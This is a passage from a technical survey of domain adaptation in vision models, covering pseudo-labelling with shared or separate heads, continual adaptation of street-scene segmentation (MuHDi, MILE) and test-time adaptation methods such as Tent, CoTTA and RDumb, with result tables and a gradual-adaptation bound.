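The learned matrix still improved accuracy. Over twelve pairs of domains from DomainNet, a collection of images in different styles, accuracy was 65.3 percent when the pseudo-labels were treated as correct, 69.6 with the learned matrix and 72.5 with the true one. Better pseudo-labels helped more than the learned matrix did. When they came from a labelling network that had trained on more images, treating them as correct gave 71.5 percent. Correcting one confusion can worsen another. In one comparison on VisDA-2017, with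 the same labelling network, the matrix raised accuracy on trucks from 37.2 to 54.7 percent but lowered it on cars from 85.4 to 77.9.

### The case for sharing a head

A shared head can be useful because it is restrictive. Deng, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamic Instance Domain Adaptation*, argue that this restriction forces the features of both domains to be separable by the same boundaries, which brings the features of each class together across domains. Their network adds a correction to each image's features before they reach the head. In the example, such a correction could subtract 0.8 from every scan, and the source boundary would then be right for both domains.

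They tested the network on PACS, where it learns from three labelled styles of picture and adapts to a fourth. The same pseudo-labelling method scored 88.9 percent without the correction, 90.4 percent with ordinary extra layers, and 91.8 percent with corrections computed for each image. All three versions had a shared head, so the experiment shows that a flexible encoder makes sharing work better, but it doesn't test whether sharing beats separate heads.

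The method also depends on good pseudo-labels. On DomainNet, so few images passed the 0.95 threshold that Deng and colleagues weighted labels by confidence instead. Accuracy on infographics was 28.6 percent, three points below a competing method, probably because irrelevant content in the images made the pseudo-labels noisy.

A separate target head works badly for a class that gets no pseudo-labels. If no scan is pseudo-labelled "bench", every training step on a scan lowers the target head's score for "bench", and nothing raises it. A shared head still learns to recognise benches from the synthetic models. Sharing is therefore safer when pseudo-labels are scarce or some classes have none, provided the encoder can produce similar features for both domains. Separate heads make more sense when the features of a class still differ between domains and every class has enough reliable pseudo-labels.

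Some methods use a second head to limit the effect of wrong pseudo-labels, rather than to learn a different decision boundary. *Dual Classification Head Self-training Network for Cross-scene Hyperspectral Image Classification* (2025) describes a design in which only the extra head trains on pseudo-labels, so errors in them don't directly affect the head that produces the pseudo-labels. The errors can still affect that head indirectly if training on the pseudo-labels changes the shared encoder.

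Liu and colleagues combine the two approaches. They train a target head on pseudo-labels, then adjust the encoder so that this head also works on the source. With $L_S$ for the loss on true source labels, the main objective is

$$L_S(\text{source head})+L_S(\text{target head})$$

If the pseudo-labels are poor, the target head should do badly on the source data, where its errors can be measured against true labels. This check resembles reverse validation, which Ganin and colleagues used to choose settings for DANN, but here it guides training.

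On VisDA-2017, standard self-training with a shared head reached 64.9 percent, and the two-head version reached 70.1. Adding a gentler penalty on uncertain predictions, which doesn't push doubtful labels all the way to certainty, raised the shared-head version to 73.4 percent and the two-head version to 77.5. Avoiding overconfidence therefore mattered at least as much as adding the second head.

Methods also differ in how much they gain from adjusting the source head. *Source-Free Domain Adaptation for Multi-Label Image Classification* (2026) reran several methods with the source head frozen. When adapting from clip art to photographs, one method's mean average precision fell from 68.4 to 62.5. Another method's score changed by only 0.36 points, which was within the variation between runs. This second method already took its pseudo-labels from a separate teacher network, so an adjustable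 head added little.

### Which head to keep

After adapting to a single target, engineers can discard one of the two heads. RefRec needs only the target head for new scans. Liu and colleagues instead test with the source head, because they use the target head only to adapt the encoder during training.

When domains arrive in sequence, performance on the old ones still matters. Suppose refinement has corrected every pseudo-label in the example, so that the target head's boundary lies at 2.3, halfway between scanned chairs and scanned benches. The target head then classifies every scan correctly but mislabels 30 percent of the synthetic benches as chairs, while the source head still mislabels 30 percent of the scanned chairs as benches. A system that serves both domains must keep both heads, add another for each new scanner, and choose the right one for every object, which is hard if the object's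 domain isn't given.

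## Street scenes: adapting to one unlabelled dataset after another

*Multi-Head Distillation for Continual Unsupervised Domain Adaptation in Semantic Segmentation* (Saporta, Douillard and colleagues, 2022) introduces MuHDi, a method for street scenes, where the network has to label every pixel as road, vehicle, person and so on. MuHDi trains a new head for each domain, transfers what it has learned to a single shared head, and then discards the new head, so it doesn't have to store one for every domain.

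### What each step can use

The source domain is GTA5, a set of 24,966 labelled images from the video game. The targets are real street images without labels, and they arrive one dataset at a time: Cityscapes from Germany and nearby countries, then the Indian Driving Dataset (IDD), then Mapillary Vistas from cities around the world. At each step, training can use the labelled GTA5 images, the new target's images, and the model from the previous step, but not images from earlier targets.

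Like other unlabelled sequences, this one lies between domain adaptation and domain-incremental learning. The target images are unlabelled, as in domain adaptation, but the final model has to do well on every target without information about which one an image comes from, as in domain-incremental learning. GTA5 doesn't count towards the score.

Other work under similar names assumes access to different data. *CONDA* (2022) adapts without any earlier training data, while *Continual Unsupervised Domain Adaptation for Semantic Segmentation* (Kim, Yoo and colleagues, 2020) adds a memory module for each target. Having the labelled source data available throughout helps considerably, because every step can train on some correct labels.

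### A specialist, a frozen copy and a generalist

The first step is ordinary adaptation from GTA5 to Cityscapes with AdvEnt, an existing adversarial method. Its domain classifier works on the network's output instead of its features. For each pixel and class, it receives $-P\log P$, where $P$ is the predicted probability. This value is close to 0 when $P$ is near 0 or 1 and higher in between, so it shows where predictions are uncertain. To fool the domain classifier, the network has to make predictions on the real streets of Cityscapes that look as confident as those on GTA5.

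When IDD arrives, MuHDi freezes a copy of the model and continues training the original, which now has two heads on one feature extractor. The specialist head handles only the new target. It learns from the true GTA5 labels and from adversarial alignment between GTA5 and IDD:

$$L_{\text{spec}}=L_{\text{seg}}(\text{GTA5})+\lambda_{\text{adv}}\,L_{\text{adv}}(\text{IDD})$$

The generalist head has to handle all targets so far. It learns from two teachers by knowledge distillation. On IDD images it copies the specialist's probabilities, and on GTA5 images it copies those of the frozen model. With $s$, $o$ and $g$ for the outputs of the specialist, the old model and the generalist, its loss is

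$$L_{\text{gen}}=\mathbb{E}_{x\in\text{IDD}}\left[\mathrm{KL}(s\,\|\,g)\right]+\lambda_{\text{prev}}\,\mathbb{E}_{x\in\text{GTA5}}\left[\mathrm{KL}(o\,\|\,g)\right]$$

The Kullback–Leibler divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)=\sum_c q_c\log(q_c/p_c)$, is summed over all pixels and is zero when the two outputs are identical. Saporta and colleagues set $\lambda_{\text{prev}}$ to 0.00001. Taken literally, this value would give the old model almost no influence, so their code probably scales the two terms differently.

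A further loss, Local POD, keeps the feature extractor itself from drifting. It compares each layer $l$ of the new extractor with the same layer of the frozen one on GTA5 images:

$$L_{\text{feat}}=\frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\left\|\psi\left(F^{l}_{\text{new}}\right)-\psi\left(F^{l}_{\text{old}}\right)\right\|^2$$

where $\psi$ averages the features along rows and columns at several scales, which preserves roughly where things are in the image. The complete loss is

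$$L=L_{\text{spec}}+\lambda_{\text{dd}}\,L_{\text{gen}}+\lambda_{\text{fd}}\,L_{\text{feat}}$$

After training, only the extractor and the generalist head are used. From the second step on, the generalist head never trains directly on true labels, which affect it only through its teachers and the shared extractor.

The split into specialists and a generalist comes from MTKT, an earlier method for targets that are all available at once (Saporta, Vu and colleagues, 2021, *Multi-Target Adversarial Frameworks for Domain Adaptation in Semantic Segmentation*). Adversarial training is unstable, and more so when one head is trained with several adversarial losses. MTKT therefore gives each target its own head and trains a shared head only by distillation. Adding an adversarial loss to the shared head as well lowered the average score by 0.9 points.

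### How distillation preserves old behaviour

Suppose the old model gives a GTA5 pixel the probabilities 0.7 for "vehicle", 0.2 for "human" and 0.1 for "object", and that training on IDD has moved the new model to 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. The gradient of the divergence on each class score has the same form as for ordinary labels, with the old model's probability in place of the label:

$$\frac{\partial\,\mathrm{KL}(o\,\|\,g)}{\partial z_c}=g_c-o_c$$

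Here it is −0.2, 0.2 and 0, so training raises the score for "vehicle", lowers the one for "human", and stops when the probabilities match the old ones. Training on a true label of "vehicle" would keep raising that probability towards 1. The old output also records how close the model came to a different answer, so it contains more information about the model's decision boundaries than a label does. Since the new model starts with the old one's weights, this loss starts at zero and grows only if the new model's outputs move away from the old one's.

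All of this uses GTA5 images, although the aim is to preserve performance on Cityscapes. Saporta and colleagues assume that adversarial alignment has brought the features of the two datasets close together. If a bus in GTA5 and a bus in Cityscapes have the same features, preserving the head's output for one also preserves it for the other.

But the extractor changes too, and features that were the same in the old extractor may differ in the new one. In the earlier example with the single feature $u+wv$, let city A be the labelled source, B the old target and C the new one. Aligning A with B set $w$ to 1, which gave both cities an average feature of 0. Aligning A with C now sets $w$ to 0.5. Every feature in A stays the same, so distillation on images from A detects no change. In B, however, the average rises to 0.5, and cars, which lie 0.4 below it, end up above the threshold of 0, so the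 model calls every car in B a bus while still classifying A and C perfectly.

GTA5 is far more varied than a city described by two numbers, so keeping the network's behaviour fixed on its images leaves much less room for such failures. But those images can't cover what the game lacks. It is set in a fictional Los Angeles and presumably contains no auto-rickshaws. If a model has learned from IDD to mark them as vehicles, no GTA5 image directly protects that knowledge when the model adapts to Mapillary.

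### Results on two and three targets

Saporta and colleagues merged the datasets' labels into seven broad classes, such as "vehicle", "human" and "construction". The table shows mean intersection over union, in percent, after adaptation to Cityscapes and then IDD. The last column shows what share of the 3.7-point gap between sequential adaptation and MTKT each version closes.

| Method | Cityscapes | IDD | Average | Gap closed |
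|---|---|---|---|---|
| After Cityscapes only | 69.0 | 61.5 | 65.2 | – |
| Sequential adaptation, one head | 63.6 | 65.4 | 64.5 | 0% |
| With one kind of distillation (two versions) | 65.3 and 66.4 | 65.3 and 65.5 | 65.3 and 65.9 | 22% and 38% |
| With output and feature distillation | 66.8 | 65.5 | 66.2 | 46% |
| MuHDi: both, with two heads | 68.0 | 65.3 | 66.7 | 59% |
| Both targets merged, one head | 70.0 | 64.8 | 67.4 | 78% |
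| Both targets together, MTKT | 70.4 | 65.9 | 68.2 | 100% |

Adapting a single head to IDD lowered the score on Cityscapes by 5.4 points and raised it on IDD by only 3.9, so the average fell. With MuHDi, the Cityscapes score fell by only 1.0 point, and the IDD score was almost the same as with the single head. Of MuHDi's 2.2-point gain over sequential adaptation, 1.7 points came from the two kinds of distillation and 0.5 from the second head.

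These differences are small, and the table gives one result per version, with no repeated runs. In the MTKT experiments, the same starting point (AdvEnt adapted from GTA5 to Cityscapes alone) scored 69.8 on Cityscapes and 63.3 on IDD. Its average of 66.5 is 1.3 points higher than in the MuHDi experiments, and almost as high as MuHDi's score after both steps. The reduction in forgetting from 5.4 points to 1.0 is too large to dismiss as variation between runs, but such variation could well explain the half-point improvement from the second head.

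With Mapillary as a third target, the pattern is similar:

| Method | Cityscapes | IDD | Mapillary | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential adaptation, one head | 67.4 | 63.6 | 70.0 | 67.0 |
| MuHDi | 69.4 | 65.0 | 70.2 | 68.2 |
| All targets merged, one head | 69.8 | 65.6 | 68.0 | 67.8 |
| All targets together, MTKT | 70.4 | 65.9 | 71.1 | 69.1 |

MuHDi closes 57 percent of the gap to MTKT here and does better than merging all the targets. On Cityscapes, it scored 53.2 on people and 78.2 on vehicles, while sequential adaptation scored 47.3 and 72.9, so forgetting hurt performance on the classes that matter most for safety, among others.

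The order of the datasets probably makes forgetting look milder. With sequential adaptation, the Cityscapes score was 63.6 after IDD but recovered to 67.4 after Mapillary. Mapillary covers cities worldwide, so adapting to it probably works partly like replaying European streets. Saporta and colleagues tried only this order, and a sequence ending with IDD might have shown more forgetting.

The labelled source probably helps as well. In *Principles of Forgetting in Domain-Incremental Semantic Segmentation in Adverse Weather Conditions*, Kalb and Beyerer (2023) trained a network on Cityscapes and then fine-tuned it on a single weather or light condition, with true labels but no old images. Its Cityscapes score fell from 72.0 to 38.8 after training on rain and to 45.9 after training on night. Even a network pretrained on ImageNet, like the one in MuHDi, lost between 19 and 29 points. Their network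 had to separate 19 classes instead of seven, which makes forgetting easier, but these losses are still much larger than 5.4 points.

Kalb and Beyerer's experiments also show that protecting an output head isn't enough. They fed the features from each layer of the fine-tuned network into the remaining layers of the original one and found that much of the damage had already occurred in the earliest layers. Feature distillation is therefore an important part of MuHDi, since it acts directly on these layers. Recomputing the network's running averages on old and new images together, without changing any weights, recovered 19.4 points after fine-tuning on rain but only 5.8 after fog. Varied colours in the first training set, better pretraining and a different way of rescaling features reduced forgetting to between 7 and 11 points, without replay or distillation.

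How well a method adapts to each target may matter more than how it handles several targets. Xu, Ghamisi and Avrithis (2024), in *Multi-Target Unsupervised Domain Adaptation for Semantic Segmentation without External Data*, combined adversarial alignment with a slowly averaged teacher network and image style transfer. Their network averaged 73.8 when adapted to Cityscapes and IDD together, well above MTKT's 68.2. It still averaged 72.4 over both datasets when adapted to Cityscapes alone.

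They also adapted to a new target without using the source or the earlier targets, and reported an average of 73.7. That averages the scores of two models, one adapted from IDD to Cityscapes and scored on Cityscapes, and the other adapted from Cityscapes to IDD and scored on IDD. Both scores are on the newest domain, so the average doesn't measure forgetting.

### When the two teachers disagree

Learning without Forgetting applies distillation to the new images, where the previous model's soft pseudo-labels may be wrong. If MuHDi did the same, its two teachers could give the generalist conflicting targets. Suppose the specialist gives an auto-rickshaw in IDD a probability of 0.9 for "vehicle" and the old model gives it 0.2. With equal weights, the generalist would learn to predict 0.55, the same kind of compromise as for an image with two labels.

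MuHDi avoids this direct conflict because its teachers never label the same image. The old model labels only GTA5 images, and the specialist teaches the generalist only on images from the new target. Results with ILT, a distillation method for segmentation that uses no old images and so distils the old model on new ones, suggest that this is a sensible precaution. Muralidhara, Schuster and Stricker (2025), in *Domain-Incremental Semantic Segmentation for Autonomous Driving under Adverse Driving Conditions*, trained networks on Cityscapes and then on ACDC, a dataset of fog, rain, snow and night, with labels for both. Fine-tuning finished at 41.6 on Cityscapes and 61.8 on ACDC, while ILT did worse on both, at 37.6 and 36.2. ILT also freezes the lower part of the network, which may explain much of its low score on ACDC.

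MuHDi's generalist can still receive conflicting targets for similar images. Adversarial alignment trains the network to give IDD images features that resemble those of GTA5 images. When the teachers' predictions differ, closer alignment brings the generalist nearer to having two different targets for the same features, and it would again learn a compromise between them.

The experiments don't show how often this happens. In the version with distillation but only one head, the head learned from each GTA5 pixel's true label, the old model's output and the adversarial loss. Splitting the head raised the Cityscapes score from 66.8 to 68.0. Less conflict between labels could explain the improvement, but so could more stable adversarial training. Saporta and colleagues report neither how often the teachers disagree nor what happens when the old model labels the new images. They also didn't try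 distilling on stored Cityscapes images, which would show how much accuracy is lost by using GTA5 instead.

The specialist's outputs are soft pseudo-labels too, and the generalist inherits their errors. MTKT trains its specialists for 20,000 steps before the shared head starts to learn from them, because early predictions on the targets are very noisy. A second round of training on selected pseudo-labels raised MTKT's average on Cityscapes and IDD from 68.2 to 69.8. Also restricting distillation to pixels where the predictions agreed with those pseudo-labels did not help, giving 69.7.

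### MILE: a small set of weights for each domain

If every domain has labels, a system can avoid the compromise in a single generalist by keeping separate weights for each domain. MILE, or Mixture of Incremental LoRA Experts, does this without storing a complete network each time. It uses low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves a weight matrix $W$ unchanged and learns a small correction to it:

$$W_t=W+B_tA_t$$

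If $W$ has 1,024 rows and 1,024 columns, it contains about a million weights. With rank 16, $B_t$ has 16 columns and $A_t$ has 16 rows, so together they contain only about 33,000 weights. In MILE, the corrections for one domain come to 5 percent of the network's parameters. Training on a new domain leaves the shared network and the earlier corrections unchanged, so nothing stored in them is lost.

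The system then has to choose a set of corrections for each test image. For every domain, MILE stores a prototype $\mathbf p_t$, the average of the training images' features in a separate, frozen network $f$. It selects the domain whose prototype points in the direction most similar to the new image's features:

$$\hat t(x)=\arg\max_t\;\frac{f(x)\cdot\mathbf p_t}{\|f(x)\|\,\|\mathbf p_t\|}$$

A trained domain classifier could itself forget earlier domains, but adding a prototype leaves the others unchanged.

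Muralidhara and colleagues tested MILE on the same two sequences of street scenes as fine-tuning, one across regions and the other from clear daylight through fog, rain, snow and night. These are average scores over all domains at the end:

| Method | Three regions | Five weather and light conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 59.76 | 58.85 |
| Separate networks, domain given | 68.72 | 59.51 |
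| MILE, domain inferred | 66.87 | 64.14 |
| MILE, domain given | 67.57 | 64.42 |
| All domains trained together | 64.64 | 66.85 |

Across regions, MILE comes within two points of separate networks and beats joint training. Across weather conditions it beats separate networks, presumably because the small fog, rain, snow and night datasets are enough to train the corrections but not a whole network. Wrong choices of domain lower the score by only 0.7 points on average in one sequence and 0.3 in the other. Distillation from an old model can hurt performance on a new domain. In the weather sequence, ILT scored 39.2 on night images, against 50.9 for fine-tuning and 50.0 for MILE.

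MILE's score of 66.87 isn't comparable to MuHDi's 66.7, because MILE learned from true labels and had to distinguish 19 classes, while MuHDi adapted without target labels and had seven.

Separate weights also allow domains to have different classes. When IDD kept all 26 of its classes, MILE averaged 65.06 over the three regions, close to the 65.87 that separate networks averaged. In that test, the system was told which domain each image came from. Without that information, it could send an IDD image to the Cityscapes weights, which cannot assign the label "auto-rickshaw".

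Misidentifying the domain doesn't always reduce accuracy. An earlier system by the same group, described in the 2025 paper, keeps a full network for each domain and chooses between them with small autoencoders, networks that compress an image and rebuild it. The system picks the domain whose autoencoder rebuilds the image best. It always distinguished Cityscapes from ACDC correctly, but it identified the right condition only 77 percent of the time among five in SHIFT, a synthetic driving dataset. Even so, accuracy on some conditions was higher than with the network trained for that condition, probably because another network suited certain images better.

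Swinnen and Tuytelaars (2026), in *Remembering by Reconstructing*, blend the corrections instead of choosing one set. Their network has a second head that fills in hidden parts of each video frame. During use, the system adjusts the blend every 16 frames, without labels, to improve this reconstruction. The method relies on neighbouring frames coming from the same place, so it suits a moving camera but not a shuffled collection of photographs.

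On video from a walk through five campus environments, the blend scored 0.458 on the Dice measure of overlap, where 1 is perfect. Choosing the nearest cluster of stored features, a method similar to MILE's, scored 0.448, which is within about one and a half standard deviations of the blend's score. Fine-tuning scored 0.326, and always using the correct domain's weights scored 0.475. The training and test labels came from another segmentation model, SAM 3, so these scores measure agreement with SAM 3, including any mistakes it made.

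## Changing image streams: a model that trains on its own predictions

MuHDi can train on labelled images at every step, and it receives a signal when a new dataset begins. A classifier already in use often has neither. If fog, snow or dust changes the camera's images, they arrive without labels or warning, and the classifier must classify each one immediately. In continual test-time adaptation, the classifier keeps training on this stream, using its own predictions as labels.

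The standard experiments imitate such a stream with artificially corrupted images. CIFAR-10-C contains the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10 in 15 corrupted versions, including noise, blur, fog and JPEG compression. CIFAR-100-C and ImageNet-C apply the same kinds of corruption to datasets with more classes. Researchers test a network trained on clean images on one corruption after another, usually at the highest of five severity levels, and score its predictions as each batch arrives.

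### Surer with every batch

A simple method called Tent trains the network to be more certain. It minimises the entropy of each prediction, $H=-\sum_c p_c\log p_c$, whose gradient on the class scores is

$$\frac{\partial H}{\partial z_c}=-p_c\left(\log p_c+H\right)$$

Suppose the network assigns a blurred picture probabilities of 0.6 for "cat" and 0.4 for "dog". The gradient is about −0.10 for "cat" and 0.10 for "dog", so training makes "cat" more likely, whether or not the picture shows a cat. One round of this training produces the confirmation bias seen with the point clouds, and a stream can repeat the process thousands of times.

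Tent trains only the few weights that rescale and shift the features in the batch normalisation layers. It also recomputes these layers' means and variances from each batch. In *Continual Test-Time Domain Adaptation*, Wang, Fink and colleagues (2022) tested Tent on whole sequences of corruptions and compared it with their own method, CoTTA. The table shows their results, which are now old, as average error in percent.

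| Method | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-100-C | ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 43.5 | 46.4 | 82.4 |
| Fresh means and variances only | 20.4 | 35.4 | 72.1 |
| Tent | 20.7 | 60.9 | 66.5 |
| CoTTA | 16.2 | 32.5 | 63.0 |

On CIFAR-100-C, Tent's error on the first corruption was 37.2 percent, compared with 42.1 percent for using fresh means and variances alone. By the fifteenth corruption, Tent's error had reached 90.4 percent, while the simpler method's was 41.2 percent. On CIFAR-10-C, resetting Tent to the original network at every new corruption lowered its error from 20.7 to 18.6 percent, but this requires knowing when the corruption changes.

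### How CoTTA slows the errors down

CoTTA uses two copies of the network, a student that trains on each batch and a teacher that supplies the pseudo-labels and the final answers. The teacher never trains directly. After each step, its weights $\theta'$ move slightly towards the student's weights $\theta$:

$$\theta'\leftarrow\alpha\,\theta'+(1-\alpha)\,\theta$$

With $\alpha$ at the usual value of 0.999, one bad batch hardly affects the teacher.

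When the original network's prediction for an image has low confidence, CoTTA also averages the teacher's predictions over 32 copies of the image, altered with changes such as blur, noise and different colours. It skips this step when the confidence is high, because altering those images sometimes lowers accuracy.

After each step, CoTTA also resets a random 1 percent of the student's weights to their original values. The chance that a weight has not been reset after $n$ steps is $0.99^n$, which is about one half after 69 steps and less than 1 percent after 500. On average, a weight has therefore trained for only about 100 steps since its last reset.

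On CIFAR-10-C, the averaged teacher lowered the error from Tent's 20.7 percent to 18.3. Adding averaged predictions over altered copies of each image lowered it to 17.4, and restoring some weights to their original values lowered it to 16.2. The better pseudo-labels slowed the accumulation of errors, but the error still rose on later corruptions unless weights were also restored.

Wang and colleagues also took a network trained on Cityscapes and tested it on street scenes in fog, at night, in rain and in snow, repeating the sequence ten times. Tent's score on fog fell from 69.0 in the first round to 61.8 in the tenth, while CoTTA's stayed at about 70.9. The network trains on fog again each time fog returns, so the experiment measures whether it can still adapt, although the paper describes it as a test of forgetting. The network is never tested on fog straight after snow with its weights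 held fixed. All the paper's scores are for the current images, so CoTTA addresses a sequence of adaptation problems, and its accuracy on earlier domains remains unmeasured.

### Resetting everything

The streams in these experiments were also short. In *RDumb*, Press, Schneider and colleagues (2023) built streams of 7.5 million images, ten times as long as the usual ImageNet-C sequence. They put two corruptions on every image and gradually strengthened one while weakening the other. They chose the strengths so that an unadapted network would have the same accuracy throughout, because otherwise a hard stretch of images could look like a decline in the method's performance. Choosing the strengths took test runs on more than 463 million corrupted images.

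The paper's own method, RDumb, restores the original weights every 1,000 steps. Between resets, it trains with ETA, a variant of Tent that skips images with uncertain predictions and images whose predictions resemble the average prediction so far. A related method, EATA, never resets but penalises changes that move the weights away from their original values. The table shows accuracy in percent, with the long streams (called CCC) at three levels of difficulty.

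| Method | ImageNet-C | CCC, easy | CCC, medium | CCC, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 18.0 | 34.1 | 17.3 | 1.5 |
| Fresh means and variances only | 31.5 | 42.6 | 27.9 | 6.8 |
| Tent | 15.6 | 3.9 | 1.4 | 0.5 |
| CoTTA | 34.0 | 14.9 | 7.7 | 1.1 |
| ETA | 43.8 | 41.4 | 1.1 | 0.2 |
| EATA | 41.8 | 48.2 | 35.4 | 8.7 |
| RDumb | 46.5 | 49.3 | 38.9 | 9.6 |

Press and colleagues say that a method has collapsed when its accuracy falls below that of the unadapted network. CoTTA and ETA did not collapse on ImageNet-C but did on the longer streams. EATA avoided collapse on the longer streams until Press and colleagues replaced the network with a vision transformer. With the transformer, EATA scored 38.5 percent on the medium streams, compared with 42.0 percent for the unadapted transformer and 50.2 percent for RDumb.

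Resetting loses little accuracy because ETA adapts quickly. On a new corruption, ETA reached its best accuracy after about 12,500 images, or 200 steps, and then declined more slowly than it had risen. In tests on separate corruptions, accuracy was 42.1 percent with a reset every 125 steps, 46.7 percent with one every 1,000 steps and 46.4 percent with one every 2,000. The exact interval matters little as long as the network has time to adapt before the next reset.

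RDumb's success also suggests that the other methods learned little of lasting use from the earlier part of a stream. If adapting to earlier corruptions had helped much with later ones, discarding that training every 1,000 steps should have lowered accuracy. Accuracy rose instead, so on these streams the accumulated errors outweighed any benefit from the earlier training.

Resets aren't a complete safeguard. On the hardest streams with a Swin transformer, RDumb scored 8.0 percent, below the unadapted network's 9.3. Growing weights, the warning sign that Press and colleagues examined, appeared only after accuracy had collapsed, too late to trigger a reset that would prevent the collapse. Press and colleagues also measured accuracy only on the current images. RDumb is unsuited to domain-incremental learning because each reset erases everything it has learned since deployment.

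### Freezing the teacher

An averaged teacher delays the problem rather than removing it, as Sójka, Masana and colleagues (2026) found in *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation*. Writing out the averaging rule over $n$ steps gives

$$\theta'_n=\alpha^n\theta_0+(1-\alpha)\sum_{i=1}^{n}\alpha^{n-i}\theta_i$$

where $\theta_0$ is the original network and $\theta_i$ the student after step $i$. With $\alpha=0.999$, the original network still has 37 percent of the weight after 1,000 steps, but less than 1 percent after 5,000. One of the 7.5-million-image streams takes about 117,000 steps with batches of 64. By then the teacher consists almost entirely of past students, including their mistakes, and it passes those mistakes back to the current student as labels.

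Sójka and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 1, which keeps the teacher as it was before deployment. Its pseudo-labels still contain errors, but the student's training can no longer make them worse. The student makes the final predictions, and it can become more accurate than its teacher because the two see differently altered versions of each image. MuHDi also used a frozen network as an anchor, though it could also use labelled images from a game.

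They tested this change on four methods with averaged teachers, using five long streams and two batch sizes. The original versions finished at least one point below the unadapted network in 21 of 40 cases, compared with three for the versions with frozen teachers. The table shows some of the accuracies with batches of 64. AdaContrast, another method with an averaged teacher, trains the network to give altered versions of the same image similar features.

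| Method | CIFAR-10-C, 20 rounds | ImageNet-C, 20 rounds | CCC | Average of five streams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 56.5 | 18.0 | 16.8 | 36.4 |
| Fresh means and variances only | 79.1 | 31.4 | 27.3 | 46.4 |
| CoTTA | 56.0 | 52.8 | 8.3 | 42.7 |
| CoTTA, frozen teacher | 68.3 | 35.4 | 26.3 | 45.1 |
| AdaContrast | 81.8 | 18.8 | 2.4 | 38.2 |
| AdaContrast, frozen teacher | 85.4 | 40.4 | 23.6 | 50.4 |
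| RDumb | 81.1 | 41.7 | 37.0 | 53.3 |

Freezing the teacher prevents most collapses, but it also limits what the student can learn. On 20 rounds of ImageNet-C, CoTTA scored 17.4 points lower with a frozen teacher. The original CoTTA also beat RDumb by 11 points, so keeping what the model learns over a long stream can be worthwhile when the same images return many times. But the share of images that the original network had classified correctly and CoTTA got wrong kept rising from round to round. In a 100-round test, a version of CoTTA with a very slowly updated teacher was ahead of the frozen-teacher version after 20 rounds but ended well below it.

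With batches of 64, RDumb had the best average, three years after its publication. With batches of 10, AdaContrast with a frozen teacher came first, at 48.8 percent, compared with 46.2 for RDumb. CoTTA with a frozen teacher had a lower average than fresh means and variances alone, so preventing collapse isn't enough to make training worthwhile. The long streams repeat earlier corruptions, but the network adapts throughout, and each score is again computed on the images as they arrive.

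### New classes in the stream

A stream can also contain objects that the network has never learned. *GMM-COMET* combines an averaged teacher with pseudo-labels that can include "unknown". For each known class $c$, it keeps a mean $\mu_c$ of the features, and a matrix that describes their spread. The mean changes with every batch:

$$\mu_c\leftarrow\frac{\alpha\,s_c\,\mu_c+\sum_i p_c(x_i)\,\phi(x_i)}{\alpha\,s_c+\sum_i p_c(x_i)}$$

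Here $p_c(x_i)$ is the teacher's probability that image $x_i$ belongs to class $c$, $\phi(x_i)$ is the image's compressed feature vector, and $s_c$ is the running total of such probabilities from earlier batches. With $\alpha=0.99$, as in the CIFAR experiments, a batch loses half its influence after 69 more batches. The means therefore follow the current corruption, and the influence of earlier corruptions gradually fades.

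An image close to one class gets that class as its pseudo-label, an image far from all of them gets "unknown", and the method does not train on the uncertain images in between. In the CIFAR experiments, it skips about half the images. It sets the two thresholds that separate these groups during the first 50 batches and then fixes them, so they reflect only the first domain. To limit drift, two further penalties keep the student's features close to those of the original network and the teacher.

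GMM-COMET beat the unadapted network in all 18 comparisons, across three image collections and three kinds of mismatch between old and new classes. No other tested method did. When some of the original classes were missing from the stream and no new ones appeared, its accuracy on CIFAR-100-C was 38.4 percent, compared with 31.8 for an earlier version without the teacher and the drift penalties, and 19.1 without adaptation. When old classes were missing and new ones also appeared, it beat the unadapted network on CIFAR-10-C by only 0.4 points, and the earlier version did better. A method that relied on stored prototypes often did worse than the unadapted network, probably because the prototypes went out of date as the domain changed. The evaluation scores the model once on each domain, as it passes, and averages the results. Like domain-incremental learning, it uses a long sequence of domains,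 but it does not retest the model on earlier ones.

### When small steps work

Self-training can succeed over many steps if each domain differs only slightly from the one before. In the earlier point-cloud example, synthetic chairs have seat widths between 0 and 1, benches have widths between 2 and 3, and the boundary is at 1.5. If scanning noise adds 1.5 to every width in a single step, the head classifies every scanned chair as a bench, and training on those labels can't correct the error.

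Now suppose the scanner drifts by 0.3 at a time. After the first step, chairs reach up to 1.3 and benches start at 2.3, so the old boundary still labels everything correctly. Training on these labels moves the boundary to the middle of the gap, at 1.8, where it will also label the scans correctly after the next step. After five steps, the boundary is at 3.0 and the head still classifies every new scan correctly, but it now labels all the original synthetic benches as chairs.

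Kumar, Ma and Liang (2020) present the theory in *Understanding Self-Training for Gradual Domain Adaptation*. They assume two classes in constant proportions, inputs of limited size, and linear classifiers whose weight vectors have length at most $R$. Such a classifier can keep a margin of $1/R$ between its boundary and the data. Each domain must have a classifier of this kind that does well on it, but different domains can have different classifiers. It must also be possible to turn one domain into the next without moving any example further than a distance $\rho$, which must be smaller than the margin.

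Let $L$ be a loss between 0 and 1 that also penalises right answers too close to the boundary. If $h$ has learned domain $P$ and $h'$ then trains on $h$'s labels for $n$ examples from domain $Q$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$

$$L_Q(h')\le\frac{2}{1-\rho R}\,L_P(h)+L_Q^{*}+\frac{4BR+\sqrt{2\ln(2/\delta)}}{\sqrt n}$$

where $L_Q^{*}$ is the lowest loss that any allowed classifier can have on $Q$, and $B$ limits the size of the inputs. The proof first uses the margin to show that $h$ labels most of $Q$ correctly. A good classifier for $Q$ exists, so one that fits these mostly correct labels must also do fairly well.

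Each step multiplies the old loss by at least 2, and Kumar and colleagues' bound after $T$ steps contains the factor

$$\left(\frac{2}{1-\rho R}\right)^{T+1}$$

If each shift is half the margin, this factor is $4^{T+1}$. Even with unlimited unlabelled data, a starting loss of 0.1 percent gives a limit of 25.6 percent after three steps, and after four the limit exceeds 100 percent. Kumar and colleagues also construct a sequence in which the actual loss after $T$ steps is at least $\frac{1}{2} \cdot 2^{T/2}$ times the starting loss, until it reaches 50 percent. Starting from 1 percent, it reaches at least 16 percent after ten steps. If the classes are perfectly separable and unlabelled data are unlimited, the loss can stay at zero, as in the seat example.

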